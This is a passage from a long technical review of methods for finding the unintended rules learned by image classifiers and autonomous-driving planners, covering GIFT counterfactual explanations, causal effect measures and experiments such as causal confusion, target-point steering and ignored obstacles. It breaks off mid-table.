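GIFT first searches for a counterfactual of each photograph, a small change that flips the classifier's decision. For driving scenes it uses OCTET (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which represents a scene as separate objects, so it can move a car, change its appearance or remove it. An optimiser adjusts the objects until the decision changes. The optimiser needs the classifier's gradients, so someone who can only submit images and see the decisions couldn't use this version of GIFT. The driving experiment used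 about 150 pairs of original and changed images.

Each pair is good evidence about one image but is hard to interpret. In one pair, a car appeared in the left lane, but the road also became more reflective, a street light disappeared and the dashboard got brighter. Any of these changes could have flipped the decision.

In the second stage, a vision-language model lists the differences between the two images in short phrases. The researchers included one list of their own in the prompt as an example. The model's lists were mostly accurate but occasionally included changes that weren't there.

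In the third stage, a language model reads all the lists and which way each decision changed, and looks for recurring factors. The two classes are labeled only 0 and 1, so the model can't infer a plausible rule from their names. Pooling the lists also removes ambiguity. If a red metal ball turns brown and the decision flips, the classifier might be responding to red objects, to red metal objects or to brown ones, and only other pairs can show which.

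The resulting rules are readable and global, but either model could have made something up. The fourth stage therefore tests them on the classifier.

### Measuring the effect of a feature

GIFT first checks whether a feature and the decision go together at all. A question-answering model looks at each image and reports whether it contains, say, dense traffic. GIFT then calculates

directed information = I(feature; decision) ÷ H(feature).

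H(feature) is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the feature, and I(feature; decision) is how much knowing the decision reduces that uncertainty. The ratio ranges from 0%, when the decision reveals nothing about the feature, to 100%, when it reveals everything. GIFT dropped candidates below 15% on driving scenes and photographs of faces, because editing images takes more computation than asking questions about them.

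For the remaining candidates, an editing model adds the feature to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. Let M be 1 if the classifier answers "cannot turn right" and 0 if it answers "can turn right". The effect in one image is

effect = M(image with the feature) − M(image without the feature),

and the causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average of this over all images. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, treats CaCE as the counterpart of the average treatment effect that a medical trial estimates. The classifier has an advantage over a patient here, because it can judge the same scene both with and without the treatment.

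The probability of necessary and sufficient cause, or PNS, is the share of images in which the classifier outputs "cannot turn right" with the feature and "can turn right" without it. CaCE is PNS minus the share of images with the reverse effect, where the classifier outputs "can turn right" with the feature and "cannot turn right" without it.

Ten made-up images show how this works for the candidate "car in the left lane":

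| Image | Car in left lane | Decision | Edit | Decision after edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | cannot | remove car | can | +1 |
| 2 | yes | cannot | remove car | can | +1 |
| 3 | yes | cannot | remove car | cannot | 0 |
| 4 | yes | cannot | remove car | cannot | 0 |
| 5 | yes | cannot | remove car | cannot | 0 |
| 6 | no | can | add car | cannot | +1 |
| 7 | no | can | add car | cannot | +1 |
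| 8 | no | can | add car | can | 0 |
| 9 | no | can | add car | can | 0 |
| 10 | no | cannot | add car | can | −1 |

The effects across the ten images add up to 3, so CaCE is 30%. PNS is 40% because four images changed in the expected direction. The two measures differ because image 10 changed in the opposite direction, which may mean the edit painted over whatever had been blocking the turn.

Before any editing, the classifier answered "cannot turn right" for all five images with a car in the left lane and for one of the five without, a difference of 80 percentage points. The directed information is 61%. The car's effect, as measured by the edits, is only 30 points. The remaining 50 points could come from features that tend to accompany the car, such as heavy traffic elsewhere, or from edits that didn't work.

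CaCE also differs from the share of scenes in which a rule holds. With a car in the left lane of all ten images, the classifier outputs "cannot turn right" for seven, so the rule "if there is a car in the left lane, the output is 'cannot turn right'" holds 70% of the time. Without the car, the classifier gives the same output for four images, so CaCE is 30 percentage points. The 70% is useful for predicting the classifier's output when the car is present, while CaCE measures how much the car affects that output.

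The 15% filter can wrongly discard driving rules, because many important features are rare. Suppose 2% of images show an ambulance, and the classifier outputs "cannot turn right" for all of them and for half of the other images. The directed information for "ambulance" is then only 14%, so GIFT would drop the rule without testing it, even if the ambulance caused the output in every image that shows one. If only one image in a thousand showed an ambulance, the directed information would be 9%.

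### What GIFT found

The first experiment used computer-generated pictures of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders. The researchers trained 12 classifiers, each on a hidden rule such as "contains a cyan object". In 11 cases, the language model's candidates included the hidden rule, which had the highest causal effect. In the other case, the rule was "red metal object", but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", which had effects of 42.9% and 11.6%. When the researchers entered the combination by hand, its effect was 61.6%.

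This task was easier than the score suggests. The researchers left out rules about shape or size because the model that described the changes couldn't express them. Two of the 11 successful runs produced only one candidate, so there was nothing to rank. In all 11, the hidden rule also had the highest directed information, so GIFT would have picked the same rules without editing any images. This makes sense if the pictures combine colours and materials largely at random, because then nothing else consistently accompanies a cyan object.

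Correlation and cause came apart on real photographs. A selection of the preprint's results, in per cent:

| Classifier | Candidate feature | Directed information | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | cyan object | 96.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Cyan object | cyan metal object | 26.0 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Yellow rubber object | yellow rubber object | 44.3 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| Yellow rubber object | small yellow rubber sphere | 14.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
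| Old face | receding hairline | 29.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Old face | glasses | 16.5 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Cannot turn right | dense traffic | at least 15 | 51 | 53 |
| Cannot turn right | dense traffic in left lane | at least 15 | 45 | 47 |
| Cannot turn right | dense traffic close to the car | at least 15 | 27 | 29 |

A receding hairline had the strongest association with the answer "old", but changing the hairline alone almost never changed the answer. Glasses had a weaker association but a larger effect, so the editing stage did change the conclusion here.

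The turn-right classifier came from Zemni and colleagues, who deliberately altered its training data so that vehicles on the left were associated with the label "cannot turn right", although a car on the left is rarely a reason not to turn right. GIFT had no information about this alteration, but "dense traffic in left lane" was still one of the three strongest rules it found.

The researchers also ran GIFT with parts removed. When the vision-language model described each image separately instead of listing the differences within a pair, GIFT missed the left-lane bias and found only 4 of the 12 synthetic rules. A language model asked to guess from the task alone what might be wrong with a turn-right classifier also missed the bias. It suggested 15 possibilities, including time of day, weather and bicycle lanes. In a user study, 65% of participants found the bias by looking at the counterfactual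 images themselves. GIFT needed at least 20 image pairs to find the bias reliably in the driving experiment, while three were enough for the synthetic pictures, where the descriptions contained fewer errors.

Zablocki and colleagues treat the failed guesses as evidence against several published methods that start from a language model's hypotheses. This evidence is rather weak, because a list of 200 guesses might well have included vehicles in the neighbouring lane, and the fourth stage could then have tested that guess. Still, the counterfactuals gave GIFT a way to find the bias without a lucky guess.

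### Is the left-lane rule faithful?

The preprint's title refers to a framework "for" faithful explanations, which the journal version changes to "towards". The journal abstract still says that the test keeps explanations faithful to "the model's true reasoning process". The results support the weaker claim that adding or removing certain features often changes the classifier's output.

The synthetic pictures show how imprecise the measurement is. If a classifier follows the rule "contains a cyan object" and the edits are perfect, adding a cyan object always turns a "no" into a "yes" and removing all of them does the reverse, so CaCE should be close to 100%. The classifiers were between 96% and 99% accurate, yet the 11 hidden rules that GIFT found had effects between 24% and 72%. Most of the shortfall must come from failed edits, mistakes by the question-answering model, or unexpected classifier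 responses to edited pictures. A feature with an effect of 45% could therefore matter nearly always but be hard to edit.

This makes the ranking on driving scenes difficult to interpret. "Dense traffic" had a slightly larger effect than "dense traffic in left lane", so an auditor who trusted the ranking would have put the reasonable-sounding rule first. On the synthetic pictures, a broad rule such as "cyan object" was correctly ranked just ahead of its special case, "cyan metal object", but on the driving scenes the special case was the planted fault. If the test used 200 images, as the other two experiments did, each figure also has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of the two driving rules could be due to chance.

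Adding dense traffic to a street usually puts cars in the left lane too, so the left-lane effect may account for most of the 51%. Adding cars only to the other lanes would help separate the two effects. If that rarely changed the answer, the general rule would be wrong. If it often changed the answer, both rules would be partly right. The second outcome is quite possible, since the classifier also learned from ordinary labels, and real traffic sometimes blocks a right turn.

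The researchers knew about the bias in advance, so they could tell when the method had found it. An auditor who didn't know would have had to notice that one of three similar rules made no sense. The preprint also has no control experiment with a classifier trained on unaltered data, so it isn't clear how large an effect "dense traffic in left lane" would have had without the planted bias.

Edits can also change more than intended. Pan and Bareinboim prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels alone aren't enough to work out what a scene would have looked like with one feature changed. For example, if the traffic light had been green, the cars waiting at it might have been gone. Testing a network doesn't require working this out, because the waiting cars should stay in place to isolate the effect of the light. But green lights mostly appear without queues in the photographs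 used to train an editing model, so the model might remove the cars too, and either change could then have caused the network's new decision.

A placebo edit would help measure this. The editing model could erase a patch of empty road or sky of the same size and fill it with more road or sky. If such edits flipped 10% of decisions, a causal effect of 12% would be very weak evidence for the rule.

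Even perfect edits of single features miss causes when several are each enough to produce the decision. Suppose a policy stops if it sees a pedestrian at a crosswalk or if the car ahead stops, and a scene contains both. Removing only one doesn't change the decision, so both appear irrelevant. GIFT lets users combine features by hand, and editing glasses and two kinds of wrinkles together raised the PNS for the face classifier to 28.9%. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses two ideas from logic-based explanation that address this problem. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that is enough for the decision, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose change can alter it. In the crosswalk scene, the pedestrian and the stopped car are each an abductive explanation of the stop, and the only contrastive explanation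 contains both.

### Letting an agent run the experiments

Zablocki and colleagues tried feeding the causal scores back to the language model so that it could refine its rules, but the first results were unsatisfactory. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent around such a loop. The agent is a vision-language model that receives a vision model to examine and a target such as "pedestrian". It can look up the images that the vision model scores highest, generate or edit images, and run the vision model on them. It proposes a feature that the vision model may rely on, tests the proposal and revises it.

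Once the agent settles on an answer, another copy of the language model writes descriptions for two new sets of images. Both sets show the target, but only one includes the suspected feature. An image generator produces the images, and if the vision model's average scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the agent starts again. It may do this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependencies, a much broader test than a single left-lane bias. The agent's performance improved with these rounds of self-checking.

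The agent needs only the tested model's scores, not its gradients. Its first guesses come from a language model, an approach that failed in Zablocki and colleagues' comparison, but the agent can correct them after seeing how the tested model responds. It is unknown whether this would have been enough to find the left-lane bias.

Li and colleagues report that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A policy that uses such a detector to decide when to stop for pedestrians might therefore fail more often when people cross elsewhere. However, the final check compares two groups of different pictures, not two versions of the same picture. People on crosswalks may be more fully visible than people stepping out between parked cars, which could also affect detection. Removing the crosswalk from a picture while keeping the pedestrian unchanged would give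 stronger evidence.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses no photographs. It adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one class of a classifier, and a language model then reports the patterns and biases it finds in them. This could suggest features that are missing from an auditor's test images. But a picture that produces an extreme score can differ from ordinary traffic scenes in dozens of ways, so the auditor would still need to test each suggested feature by changing it alone.

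### From a classifier to a planner

The CaCE formula needs little change for a policy that plans trajectories. M can be the share of sampled trajectories in which the planned speed falls below half a metre per second before the crosswalk. If 98 of 100 samples stop with the pedestrian in the image and 12 of 100 stop without the pedestrian, the effect in that scene is 0.86. Testing a rule with a threshold requires editing the scene in small steps, such as moving the pedestrian away from the kerb half a metre at a time. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) extends the causal concept effect to such gradual changes, though for explanations of individual images.

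An edited image can conflict with the policy's other inputs. A pedestrian must be removed from every camera view and from earlier frames, or the policy receives contradictory evidence. The car's recorded speed may also reflect the human driver's reaction to the pedestrian. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces the front-camera image, keeps the past state and the driving intent fixed, and reruns the planner. If the car was already braking in the recording, a policy that uses past speed as a shortcut would keep braking after the pedestrian was removed. The edit would show no effect, even if the pedestrian would have made the policy start braking at a point a few seconds earlier in the recording. Scenes from just before the braking began are a better choice.

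In that procedure, a small vision-language model picks at most one of ten listed edits per scene, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. A fixed list is sensible for checking known traffic rules, but no one could have found the left-lane bias with it.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, edited scenes for Alpamayo 1, a driving model from the same family as Alpamayo 2 Super. They took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes and erased one object at a time, which gave 3,062 edited images. For each one, they averaged the model's sampled trajectories and measured how far the average moved:

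average deviation = mean over all time steps of the distance between the planned position with the object and without it.

Removing a car caused the largest deviation in 78 scenes, removing a person in 48, and removing a traffic light in 41. Removing red lights caused larger deviations than removing green ones, averaging 0.76 and 0.23 metres respectively, although the colour was identifiable for only 119 of 531 lights. These results look reasonable, but the deviations have no direction, so they don't show whether the model planned to drive off once the red light was gone. That evidence is needed to support a rule about red lights.

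Much of the measured influence may also be noise. Because the trajectories are random samples, their average shifts slightly even when the erased object is irrelevant. Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. With about 15 objects per scene, chance would give roughly 0.5%, so the ranking contains some signal, but too little to trust in any one scene. In one scene, the object ranked most influential was a tennis racket. Erasing an object moved the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, about what chance would give.

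The objects ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, against 13,932 for those ranked second. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that larger objects have more influence. But larger edits may simply disturb the model more, which placebo edits could check. The model was also tested under unusual conditions, with a single still image and every other camera blanked. The paper looks unfinished, with "X, Y" where the deviation for buses should be.

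*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) measures such deviations relative to the deviation caused by blanking the cameras. This makes models easier to compare, but the reference value may be erratic because a blank image is so unlike normal input.

All of these planner studies measure the influence of individual objects or features. No published work appears to have applied GIFT's whole sequence to a trajectory planner, from counterfactuals to a list of general rules with a measured effect for each. Methods for the individual steps exist, but the search for counterfactuals would have to keep scenes consistent across several cameras and moments, and it already needed the most computation of any stage for single photographs.

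Removing an object in a simulator leaves no painted patch, because the simulator redraws the scene without the object and shows what was behind it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time from scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, keeps everything else unchanged and measures how the car's driving changes.

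## Driving experiments that exposed unintended rules

If a policy plans the same trajectory after a pedestrian disappears from the scene, it must be responding to something else. Since 2019, researchers have guessed at several unintended rules and tested them by changing a policy's inputs, training or route. Many of these guesses involve the car's own motion.

### Braking because the brake light is on

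A network that imitates a driver can mistake an effect of the driver's action for a cause of that action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the light is on" is almost always right in the recordings. But a policy with this rule never starts to brake when it drives, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

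The dashboard light was a thought experiment. In the actual tests, networks learned simple control tasks and Atari games from demonstrations. Some networks also saw the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never caught up. In Pong, seeing the previous action made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out games but worse at playing. Both kinds of network had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, so those factors don't explain the difference.

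De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies in the video game GTA V. The policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot between runs. Wang and colleagues didn't alter the past positions while the policy was driving, so the result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove that the policy copied its own motion.

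De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that also finds the rule. They train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected states. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, the method estimates which inputs help instead of trying every subset. This identifies the causes of the expert's actions, but to find out what an existing network responds to, an engineer would have to switch on the brake indicator light in that network's input.

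### The car that doesn't restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in CARLA and called it the inertia problem. The suspected rule is "if the car is standing still, don't accelerate". At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 frames, and the driver presses the accelerator only at the end. A network that never restarts would match the driver in more than 99% of those frames.

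A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. A shortage of data can't be the cause, since the share of these failures grew with the amount of training data, and extra hours of driving mostly add more examples of waiting.

The remedy was to make the network predict the car's speed from the image as well as receive it as an input. This forces the visual part of the network to pick up cues such as free space and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving again after stopping.

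Codevilla and colleagues did not test whether changing a stationary car's speed reading would make it pull away. A car that fails to notice a green light also stands still, and better visual features would help with that too. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) later trained a network explicitly to predict whether the car should stop or go. This almost eliminated time-outs, though a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. According to the paper, other vehicles can also prompt a stalled car to move, which may be why the earlier remedy helped most on empty roads.

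### Holding the current speed

Planners that learn from real recordings have a related habit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, suspected that such planners mostly continue the car's current motion. They tested VAD, a camera-based planner, on nuScenes recordings by altering either its images or its speed input:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the driver's path | Collisions | Paths that cross a kerb |
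|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects, yet its planned path was on average only 9 centimetres further from the driver's. A small network that received no images, only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command, did slightly better than VAD, with an average distance of 0.35 metres from the driver's path. VAD's good score therefore can't be due to its cameras.

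The large effect of the speed input is weaker evidence of an unintended rule, because any competent planner should change its plan when that input changes. The small effect of blank images is more suspicious, but the images still had some influence, since the share of paths that crossed a kerb rose by half without them.

Averaging also makes it harder to see where vision helps, because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. When Li and colleagues added a map-recognition task to their own simple camera-based planner, its collision rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91% when the command was to go straight but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns. The rule "the planner ignores the cameras" would therefore be too broad.

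### Steering to the next route point

Many CARLA policies receive target points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. These policies completed long routes even though they learned from fixed recordings, which should have let small steering errors add up until the car left the road. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) suspected that steering towards the next point brought the cars back into the lane each time.

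Researchers trained two versions of a policy called TransFuser. One received target points, and the other received only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection".

| | Share of route completed | Departures from the route per km |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56% | 0.86 |
| Commands, with recovery examples | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target points | 84% | 0.00 |

Training on shifted and rotated camera views, which taught the network to steer back, didn't close the gap, so a lack of recovery examples doesn't explain it. Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lane, and the planned paths of TransFuser and another policy bent towards the nearest target point.

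This rule is useful when the point is close. If the point lies beyond a bend, the car may cut the corner and enter the opposite lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the road. In one such case, the map was quite accurate but the planned path didn't follow it, so the error wasn't simply a failure to detect the bend. Replacing the part that averaged visual features over the whole scene with one that preserved their positions cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding the shifted views lowered the rate to 0.10.

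*LEAD* (2025) traces the habit to the navigation signal. It argues that a target point gives too little information about the intended route but correlates strongly with the expert's path, so the network learns to aim for the point. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) warns that improvements credited to better architectures partly reflect the same bias.

Jaeger and colleagues also found behaviour that looks like caution but has a different cause. The expert that TransFuser imitated used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), but TransFuser drove at speeds across the whole range. Near a green light, for example, the expert may have to stop or may drive on, and a network that can output only one plan learns one in between. An observer might infer the rule "slows at green lights in case they change", which describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain its cause.

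They tested this by making the network choose among the four speeds. When it always used the most probable one, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the speeds, weighted by their probability, brought the rate back down to 0.83. The averaging had been preventing collisions, though no one had designed it to.

### Why recorded drives hid these rules

As in the crosswalk replay, a policy that keeps doing what the car is already doing looks competent on recordings because the human driver starts every change. The policy is wrong only when a change begins. In a one-minute drive with four changes, recorded at ten frames a second, it would be wrong in about 4 of 600 frames.

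Tests on recorded driving rarely reveal that a policy steers to route points, because human drivers rarely leave their lane. The recordings therefore contain hardly any scenes in which the lane and the straight line to the next point lead in clearly different directions. In closed loop, the policy's own errors create such scenes.

Newer tests on recordings are meant to fix this. NAVSIM leaves out trivial scenes and scores collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort over the next four seconds, instead of distance from the human path. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) examined how much of that score requires seeing the current traffic. They replaced the images used by DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. These features contain information about the road layout and typical traffic there, but not about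 who is on the road now.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 (score) | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| RealEngine, closed loop (score) | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users (score) | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop (successful routes) | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the version with memories sometimes stopped at crosswalks and red lights that it couldn't see. Usually the car was already braking when the four-second window began, and the stored road layout helped the planner continue braking. A stop at an occupied crosswalk in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds to the pedestrian. But these results aren't evidence that DrivoR ignores pedestrians, because Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to work with memories, and the camera version may use its images differently.

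Memorising the test locations is an unlikely explanation for camera-based DrivoR's performance. When all Pittsburgh scenes were removed from its training data, its score in Pittsburgh on NAVSIM's second version rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

Closed-loop testing can miss a shortcut. On another closed-loop benchmark, whose routes are mostly straight, Löwens and colleagues measured 36.4% with cameras and 32.2% with memories. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, the target-point rule even raised the closed-loop score. *DriveE2E* (2025) argues that open-loop tests keep some value if the scenes are varied enough, since the model with the largest error on its recordings also drove worst in closed loop. That is reasonable for ranking very bad models, but *Lao Siji* (2026) finds that near-human scores on NAVSIM reflect closed-loop ability only weakly.

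To test whether a policy has learned a suspected rule instead of the intended one, researchers need scenes in which the two rules lead to different actions. The policy's own mistakes produce some of these scenes during closed-loop driving, and researchers have to build the others.

### Avoiding cones instead of obstacles

Such scenes are easy to build for PlanT 2.0 because its input is a list of objects and a simple road map instead of camera images. Moving a car only requires changing its coordinates. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025) used this to test the planner, which scores 92.4 on Bench2Drive, close to the 97.0 of the rule-based expert it learned from.

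PlanT 2.0's score suggests that it has learned to drive around obstacles in its lane. But when a construction site was moved to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if the site were blocking its way. When the large warning sign was left in the lane and the cones behind it were removed, the planned path went straight into the sign. The planner had received the sign's exact position, so this wasn't a failure of perception.

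Gerstenecker and colleagues suspected another rule in overtaking: "if the car has already turned out, the road must be clear". The expert turns out only when no traffic is coming, and the training data contains only successful manoeuvres. They rotated the car step by step in four scenes with oncoming traffic. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming cars were still there.

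Like the dashboard light, the car's angle is a result of the expert's decision that the network uses as if it were a cause. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed as an input, partly because early trials with it had suffered from causal confusion. The network evidently still learned a similar shortcut from the car's angle.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in closed loop on 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ only in one targeted change. Across seven learned models, the changes reduced the success rate by an average of 22.8% relative to the original routes. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were drivable.

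Some of the largest effects, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines driving score and success rate:

| Change | Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones removed, warning sign left | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed | SimLingo | 76 | 56 |
| Pedestrians walking along the lane | SimLingo | 99 | 20 |

Models trained in the same simulator learned to rely on different cues. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones, while TransFuser++, the successor to TransFuser, relied on the sign. TransFuser++ also uses lidar, which measures distances directly, but it still drove into walls across the road. Most of the walls showed a photograph of a road, which might look like a real road in a camera image but shouldn't affect the lidar measurements.

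Other rules held up better. When animals replaced pedestrians, or stickers partly covered a stop sign, the four strongest models mostly still slowed down. Scores in this group of tests fell by 7.2% on average. SimLingo's violations in the stop-sign test rose from 6% to 33% of scenes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the car still stopped, only too far from the line for CARLA to count it. Someone who read only the violation count could wrongly conclude that the model had failed to recognise the sign.

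### Do planners with language models look at the road?

Some newer planners contain a vision-language model and often receive the car's speed and past motion as text. This allows a new form of the old shortcut, in which the model plans from the text and neglects the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested such models on questions about driving scenes with clean images, corrupted images and no images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) points out that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, so a model can score well without using the images.

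*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) removed the prior information from the text input of language-equipped planners, and their planning got much worse. The researchers then taught the model to reason and to plan in separate stages, in case training both together had caused the problem, but it still depended on the text.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, a planner with 3 billion parameters. Its average error on nuScenes recordings rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, but its safety score in a closed-loop crash test fell by 14.6%. They conclude that closed-loop driving depends more on vision.

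The closed-loop figures are hard to interpret, though. The model collided in 76.6% of runs with the image, which left little room for its performance to get worse, and in 79.3% without it. Severely reducing the image's resolution lowered the safety score by 31.5%, about twice as much as removing the image. Rearranging large blocks of visual features raised the score by 8%. A degraded image may mislead the model, so the drop in score doesn't measure only how much the model uses its camera.

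At least one planner with a language input does rely on its sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with all inputs, 29.8 without camera images and 2.6 with language alone.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, another model in NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. They suspected that the distance it plans to travel depends on its past speed and hardly at all on whether there is an obstacle ahead. To test this, they built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 metres away. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into it.

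A plan made at one moment might still improve as the car approaches an obstacle, so they also tested the model in closed loop, using scenes reconstructed from real recordings. In 24 scenes, they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking of at most 1.4 m/s² at the relevant moments would have been enough to avoid a collision.

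Because the inserted car might have looked artificial, another test used a car that was already driving ahead in the recording and made it stop. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 could avoid the stopped car only by braking. It slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the car in 13 of them. When the car ahead kept driving, there were no collisions.

Cercola and colleagues tested whether the model could produce a full stop. Without changing its weights, they nudged each trajectory during generation towards stopping short of the obstacle's exact position. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to zero, which suggests that it could. The model could also apparently detect the obstacle, since a simple classifier could read its presence from the internal features.

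To find out what the plan depends on instead, they changed one input at a time in 120 recorded scenes. Removing the motion history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping the model's written reasoning had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for steering. As with VAD, the large response to missing speed information is partly expected, because a good planner should use that information.

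Across 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance had a reported correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to a stationary object. But most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and no braking was necessary, so a careful human driver might produce similar correlations. The paired scenes are much better evidence because the obstacle in them did require a response.

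Removing the speed input may not solve the problem. VaVAM, a video-based planner that doesn't receive its speed explicitly, collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same closed-loop scenes. Cercola and colleagues caution that the two models differ in many ways, so their failures may have different causes.

### How far one intervention goes

One well-designed intervention can refute a rule, but finding the correct replacement is harder. The rule "PlanT 2.0 drives around obstacles in its lane" is false if the planner heads straight for a warning sign. The rule "PlanT 2.0 drives around cones" fits what the planner did at the construction sites, but in closed loop it also swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it swerved because the mailbox stood where a cone would normally be. Many rules would fit both results, including "PlanT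 2.0 drives around small objects near the lane markings".

Each of these experiments also tested a rule that someone already suspected. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their policy reacted better to cars of common models and colours, a rule few people would have thought to test. GIFT generates hypotheses automatically, so it could widen the range of rules tested.

A network may also learn a rule in one training run and not in another. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same data and settings but different random seeds. One often ran into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. So an engineer would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

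A driving policy can learn rules that apply only in a simulator. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car, and the arrangement of parked cars is always recognisable. PlanT 2.0 learned to brake before the parked car moved. If the policy's car was less than 6 metres away and the parked car hadn't moved, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive on at 36 km/h, because the training data contained no late departures. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA benchmarks from its tests because their game graphics and small number of scripted scenes let policies overfit to the simulator.

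Other rules are clearly not products of CARLA. VAD learned from real recordings to rely on its own speed, and KE:SAI had to counter both the speed shortcut and the target-point shortcut in a policy trained on real driving. The evidence on Alpamayo-1.5 comes from two different simulators, so it is less likely to reflect a quirk of either one. Still, the classifier that detected obstacles from the model's features in CARLA stopped working in the reconstructed scenes, so the network can represent the same kind of hazard differently in each.

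Road recordings contain few cases that could settle this question, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. Researchers could collect more on a test track with a soft dummy car, and repeat each run without the dummy as a matching control.

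## Internal features and the reasons models give for themselves

Cercola and colleagues could detect an obstacle from Alpamayo-1.5's internal features, although the model's planned path often ran into it. Engineers can look for rules in such features, which driving logs don't contain, and in the reasons some driving models write before they act. Either source can suggest a rule quickly, but engineers then have to test whether the planned trajectory depends on that feature or reason.

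### Reading and changing a hidden state

A network processes a scene in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Suppose a made-up driving network has a hidden state of only two numbers:

| Scene | Pedestrian ahead | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
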